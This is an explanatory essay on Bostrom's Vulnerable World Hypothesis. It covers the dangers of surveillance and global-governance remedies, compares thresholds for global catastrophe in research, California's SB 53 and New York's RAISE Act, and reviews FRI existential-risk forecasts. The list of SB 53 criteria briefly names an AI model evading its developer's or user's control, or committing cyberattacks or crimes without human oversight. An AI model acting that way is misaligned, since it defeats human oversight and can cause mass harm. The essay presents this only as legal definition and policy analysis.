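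Bostrom adds a larger qualification, which he calls the bleeding world hypothesis, that the world is already losing potential value at a significant rate for lack of better technology. For example, people may care a great deal about those now dying of old age who might have lived much longer with future medicine. Roughly 60 million people die each year from all causes, so ordinary deaths reach the death criterion's total in about 21 years. Few people would call this a destructive event, but on this view slowing technology down does people great harm, and natural processes could do more harm than new inventions.

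### When the remedy is the greater danger

Preventing devastation can increase the risk of existential catastrophe. The clearest example is a complete halt to technological development, which would prevent any new black ball. Bostrom rejects this as unrealistic and says it would be harmful enough to be an existential catastrophe itself. A halt would replace a possible disaster, from which humanity might recover, with a certain and permanent loss. He favors slowing the most dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones.

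Global governance poses a similar but less certain danger. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, Bostrom writes, it could be "game over for political progress", because the regime might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Worldwide surveillance would make such a regime harder to overthrow. Bostrom calls a surveillance system kept mostly unused "turnkey totalitarianism".

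The invented figures from the earlier example show how the two goals can conflict. The remedy there reduced the probability of devastation from 20% to 5%, but had a 4% chance of creating institutions that did great harm. If one devastating event in twenty is or becomes existential, the remedy removes 0.75 percentage points of existential risk. It would then add more existential risk than it removed if the harmful institutions had more than about a one-in-five chance of becoming permanent tyrannies. If half of all devastating events were or became existential, the remedy would remove 7.5 points, and would reduce existential risk overall even if the harmful institutions were certain to become permanent tyrannies.

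People who agree about the VWH can therefore disagree about what to do. Someone concerned mainly with people alive today might accept the remedy because it prevents so many deaths, while someone concerned mainly with the distant future might refuse it unless recovery from devastation looked doubtful or the new institutions were very hard to abuse.

Bostrom suggests some safeguards against abuse, such as a surveillance system that works only with the permission of several independent parties. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might reduce the risk of totalitarianism, because frightened governments would not need to build something worse in a crisis. This is plausible if a crisis would lead to mass surveillance anyway, but otherwise the project might create an avoidable danger.

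## How does the threshold compare with others, and how likely is such an event?

Researchers and lawmakers have set many other thresholds for catastrophe, most of them lower than Bostrom's. The closest threshold with good forecasts is the death of more than 10% of humanity.

### Definitions of global catastrophe

Researchers have no agreed definition of a global catastrophic risk. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) set a much lower threshold than the VWH paper did eleven years later. They used the term loosely for risks of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. They wrote that a disaster causing 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage would not qualify, but one causing 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage would. They saw no need for a precise cut-off between these points.

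Later papers often report these figures differently. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, gives only the upper pair of figures, which makes a vague range look like a sharp threshold. Elsewhere the dollar range appears as $1 billion to $1 trillion, a tenth of the original figures.

Ten million deaths is about 0.12% of today's world population, so the 15% death criterion is roughly 125 times higher. Under their lower threshold, Bostrom and Cirkovic could count many past events as global catastrophes, including the Taiping Rebellion, the famine of China's Great Leap Forward, the Spanish flu and both world wars. None of these killed close to 15% of the world's population, but the Black Death, which is also on their list, may have reached that level.

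Other researchers define the threshold as a share of the population, so it stays proportionate as the population grows. Austen Atkinson's 1999 book on asteroid and comet impacts used 25%. Owen Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors chose about 10%, or a comparable impact, in a 2016 report on global catastrophic risks. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Components of Global Catastrophic Risks* also mentions 10%, but includes people seriously harmed, so a disease that disabled a tenth of humanity would qualify.

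The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) used a 10% death threshold with a time limit in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In a post on the tournament's AI forecasts, FRI and Rose Hadshar define a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years. A forecasting question needs a time limit so that someone can later check the answer.

### Thresholds in AI law and company frameworks

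Lawmakers apply the word "catastrophic" to far smaller harms. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a highly capable AI model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

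- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Bostrom's death criterion is about 25 million times SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths. The gap is large because the two thresholds have different purposes. SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, summarize their risk assessments when they release a model, and report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) calls this a "very light-touch approach" and puts the maximum penalty at $1 million. A safety plan burdens the public very little, so preventing even a fairly small disaster is reason enough to require one. Bostrom was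 looking for a disaster bad enough to justify worldwide surveillance and much stronger global governance.

The exact figure matters less in a law of this kind, and legislators revised it along the way. An earlier draft of SB 53 required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. New York's RAISE Act also started with a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025), but an amendment replaced this with California's definition (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

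SB 53 also requires each large developer to set its own thresholds for deciding when a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Companies may also define the harm they want to prevent. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, for example, defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. That is well above California's threshold but a tiny fraction of Bostrom's.

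The table compares the main definitions.

| Definition | Threshold | Time limit | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (2019) | 15% of people die, world GDP falls by more than 50%, or something equally bad happens | None for deaths, more than ten years for GDP | To judge when drastic prevention is justified |
| Bostrom and Cirkovic | 10 million deaths or $10 trillion qualifies, 10,000 deaths or $10 billion does not | None | To outline a field of study |
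| Atkinson (1999) | 25% of people die | None | To discuss asteroid and comet impacts |
| Cotton-Barratt and co-authors (2016) | About 10% of people die, or a comparable impact | None | To inform policy on global risks |
| FRI tournament | More than 10% of people die | Five years | To pose a question with a checkable answer |
| California Legislature, SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of property damage | A single incident | To trigger companies' legal duties |

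### Three invented events

Three hypothetical events show how much the choice of definition matters. In the first, a pandemic kills 3% of humanity in two years, and the economy soon recovers. In the second, a pandemic kills 11% in three years, again without lasting economic damage. In the third, a worldwide failure of electrical systems kills few people but cuts world GDP by 60% for twelve years. A slump that deep would probably kill many people through poverty, but the example leaves out those deaths to isolate the GDP criterion.

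| Definition | 3% die | 11% die | GDP falls by 60% for twelve years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (2019) | No | No | Yes |
| Bostrom and Cirkovic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Atkinson (1999) | No | No | No |
| Cotton-Barratt and co-authors (2016) | No | Yes | Probably, as a comparable impact |
| FRI tournament | No | Yes | No |
| California Legislature, SB 53 | Only if an AI model contributed in one of the listed ways | Only if an AI model contributed in one of the listed ways | Only if an AI model contributed in one of the listed ways and property losses exceeded $1 billion |

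In the answers for Bostrom's 2019 definition, the two criteria are separate tests. The slump easily exceeds the 2008 threshold of $10 trillion. World output is now more than $110 trillion a year, so losing 60% of it for twelve years would cost nearly $800 trillion.

Because the tournament's definition differs from Bostrom's, its forecasts include some disasters that fall short of civilizational devastation, such as the 11% pandemic, and leave out others that qualify, such as the slump.

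### What forecasters expected in 2022

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Roughly half were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, and the rest were experts in fields relevant to existential risk. Clancy (2024) describes the process in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. The organizers then merged superforecaster teams with expert teams, and finally showed each merged team the forecasts and arguments of the others. Participants could revise their forecasts after each round of discussion and typically spent dozens of hours on the task.

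FRI could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so for questions about dates after 2030, it asked participants to predict one another's forecasts and rewarded those who did so best. This encourages participants to understand other views, but nobody yet knows whether it makes forecasts about the distant future more accurate.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)'s *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median forecasts for all causes combined, and the post by FRI and Hadshar gives those for AI. Extinction here includes a fall in the human population to below 5,000.

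| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

Dividing the extinction figures by the catastrophe figures suggests that superforecasters expected roughly one in nine catastrophes to end in extinction, and experts roughly three in ten. This does not conflict with Rodriguez's finding that a disaster near Bostrom's threshold would be very unlikely to kill everyone, because "more than 10%" also includes disasters that kill nearly everyone.

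The superforecasters' estimates also bear on Bostrom's remark that it is less clear that technology is more dangerous than nature when the outcome is devastation rather than existential catastrophe. They gave nuclear war a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, AI 2.13% and engineered pathogens 0.8%. They gave natural pathogens 1% and other natural causes 0.05%. The technological risks add up to about seven times the natural ones for catastrophe, compared with about 75 times for extinction.

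Who took part and how FRI asked the question may both have skewed the numbers. Commenters on FRI's announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about existential risk is common. The experts who remained may have been unusually worried to begin with. In a separate survey, members of the public gave extinction estimates about a million times lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages. An FRI employee thought the question format affected tournament participants less, but nobody had tested that.

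Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that discussion did little to change either group's views over four months, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. They also acknowledge that even skilled forecasters have limited ability to anticipate rare or unprecedented events.

### Later evidence and forecasts

FRI has since checked 38 of the tournament's 172 questions against what happened, and reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that both groups underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3%, and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average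 probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

This is a reason to distrust the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk, because the superforecasters may have assumed slower progress. However, the two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions, and participants' accuracy did not correlate significantly with their views on long-run risk. The results so far cannot show whether 9% or 20% is the better estimate.

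The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports newer estimates from a different panel, surveyed between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The institute again asked about the deaths of more than 10% of people within five years, but gave forecasters scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

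The median AI expert put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. For a catastrophe from any cause, the median with rapid progress was 15%. In the slow scenario, experts attributed roughly 30% of the total risk to AI. Dividing 2% by 30% suggests a total of about 7%, though dividing medians gives only a rough estimate. The 15% comes from different people than the 2022 experts' 20% and assumes rapid AI progress, so it is not a straightforward update.

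In the same survey, the probability estimates depended heavily on the threshold. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. The median estimate for an AI-caused catastrophe by that date was 1% with slow progress and 5% with rapid progress.

In another study, *Prioritizing risks from AI*, 272 experts judged that, under business as usual, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of causing "catastrophic outcomes" within five years. These estimates do not show that the experts expect devastation soon, because a catastrophic outcome could be a million deaths (less than a thousandth of the death criterion), $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on a civilizational scale.

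### From 10% to 15%

Any disaster that kills 15% of humanity within five years also kills more than 10%, so a forecaster who gives the tournament's catastrophe a 9% chance must give the larger disaster a chance of 9% or less. If participants also counted ordinary deaths, which amount to between 3% and 4% of people in five years, a smaller disaster could reach the 10% threshold, and 9% would be an even looser upper limit.

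The tournament's pathogen questions give some idea of how far below the limit the true figure might be. According to Clancy, superforecasters gave a 4% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2100, and a 3.62% chance for a natural one. For more than 10% of humanity, their figures were 0.8% and 1%, so a tenfold higher death toll was about four or five times less likely. At the same proportional rate, going from 10% to 15% would reduce the probability by another 20 to 25%. The superforecasters' 9% would become about 7%, and the experts' 20% would become 15 or 16%. This estimate is rough, because wars and AI disasters may follow a different pattern, and FRI collected the 10% figures for pathogens in a separate survey after the tournament.

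The upper limit does not cover slow disasters. If a technology killed 15% of humanity evenly over twenty years, fewer than 4% would die in any five-year period, so the tournament's definition would exclude it.

The limit also doesn't cover the GDP criterion, because the catastrophe question was only about deaths. Someone could give a 7% chance to a disaster that meets the death criterion and another 5% to an economic collapse that meets only the GDP criterion. Their total for civilizational devastation would then be 12%, even if their forecast for the tournament's catastrophe was 9%.

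### Why these forecasts do not test the hypothesis

The VWH is conditional on assumptions about both technology and governance. An unconditional forecast for 2100 also depends on how soon dangerous capabilities arrive and whether governments respond in time.

Someone could be certain that the VWH is true and still give a low forecast. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that a black ball arrives by 2100, and a 50% chance that the world will have left the default condition before it does. If a black ball that arrives while the world is still in that condition has a 95% chance of causing devastation, the chance of such devastation by 2100 is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.95, or 9.5%. That is close to the superforecasters' figure for catastrophe. Someone who rejects the VWH could still forecast 20% because they expect severe natural pandemics or a few especially dangerous decades between nuclear powers.

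The forecasters' reasoning shows that they considered both conditions. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave extinction by 2100 a median chance of 1% if human-level AI arrives by 2070. The same people had given AI extinction a 0.225% chance without that assumption. In the 2026 survey, some participants doubted that an AI disaster would reach the 10% threshold because smaller disasters would first prompt governments to impose protections. If those protections included much stronger policing and global governance, these participants' low forecasts would fit the VWH well.

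A better test would specify both the technology and the state of governance. The 2026 scenarios specify how fast AI progresses but not how governments respond. Forecasters could estimate the chance of devastation if AI progress is rapid and both preventive policing and global governance remain as limited as they are now. A very high estimate would support the VWH. A low estimate would be evidence that AI is not a black ball, although some later technology could still be one.
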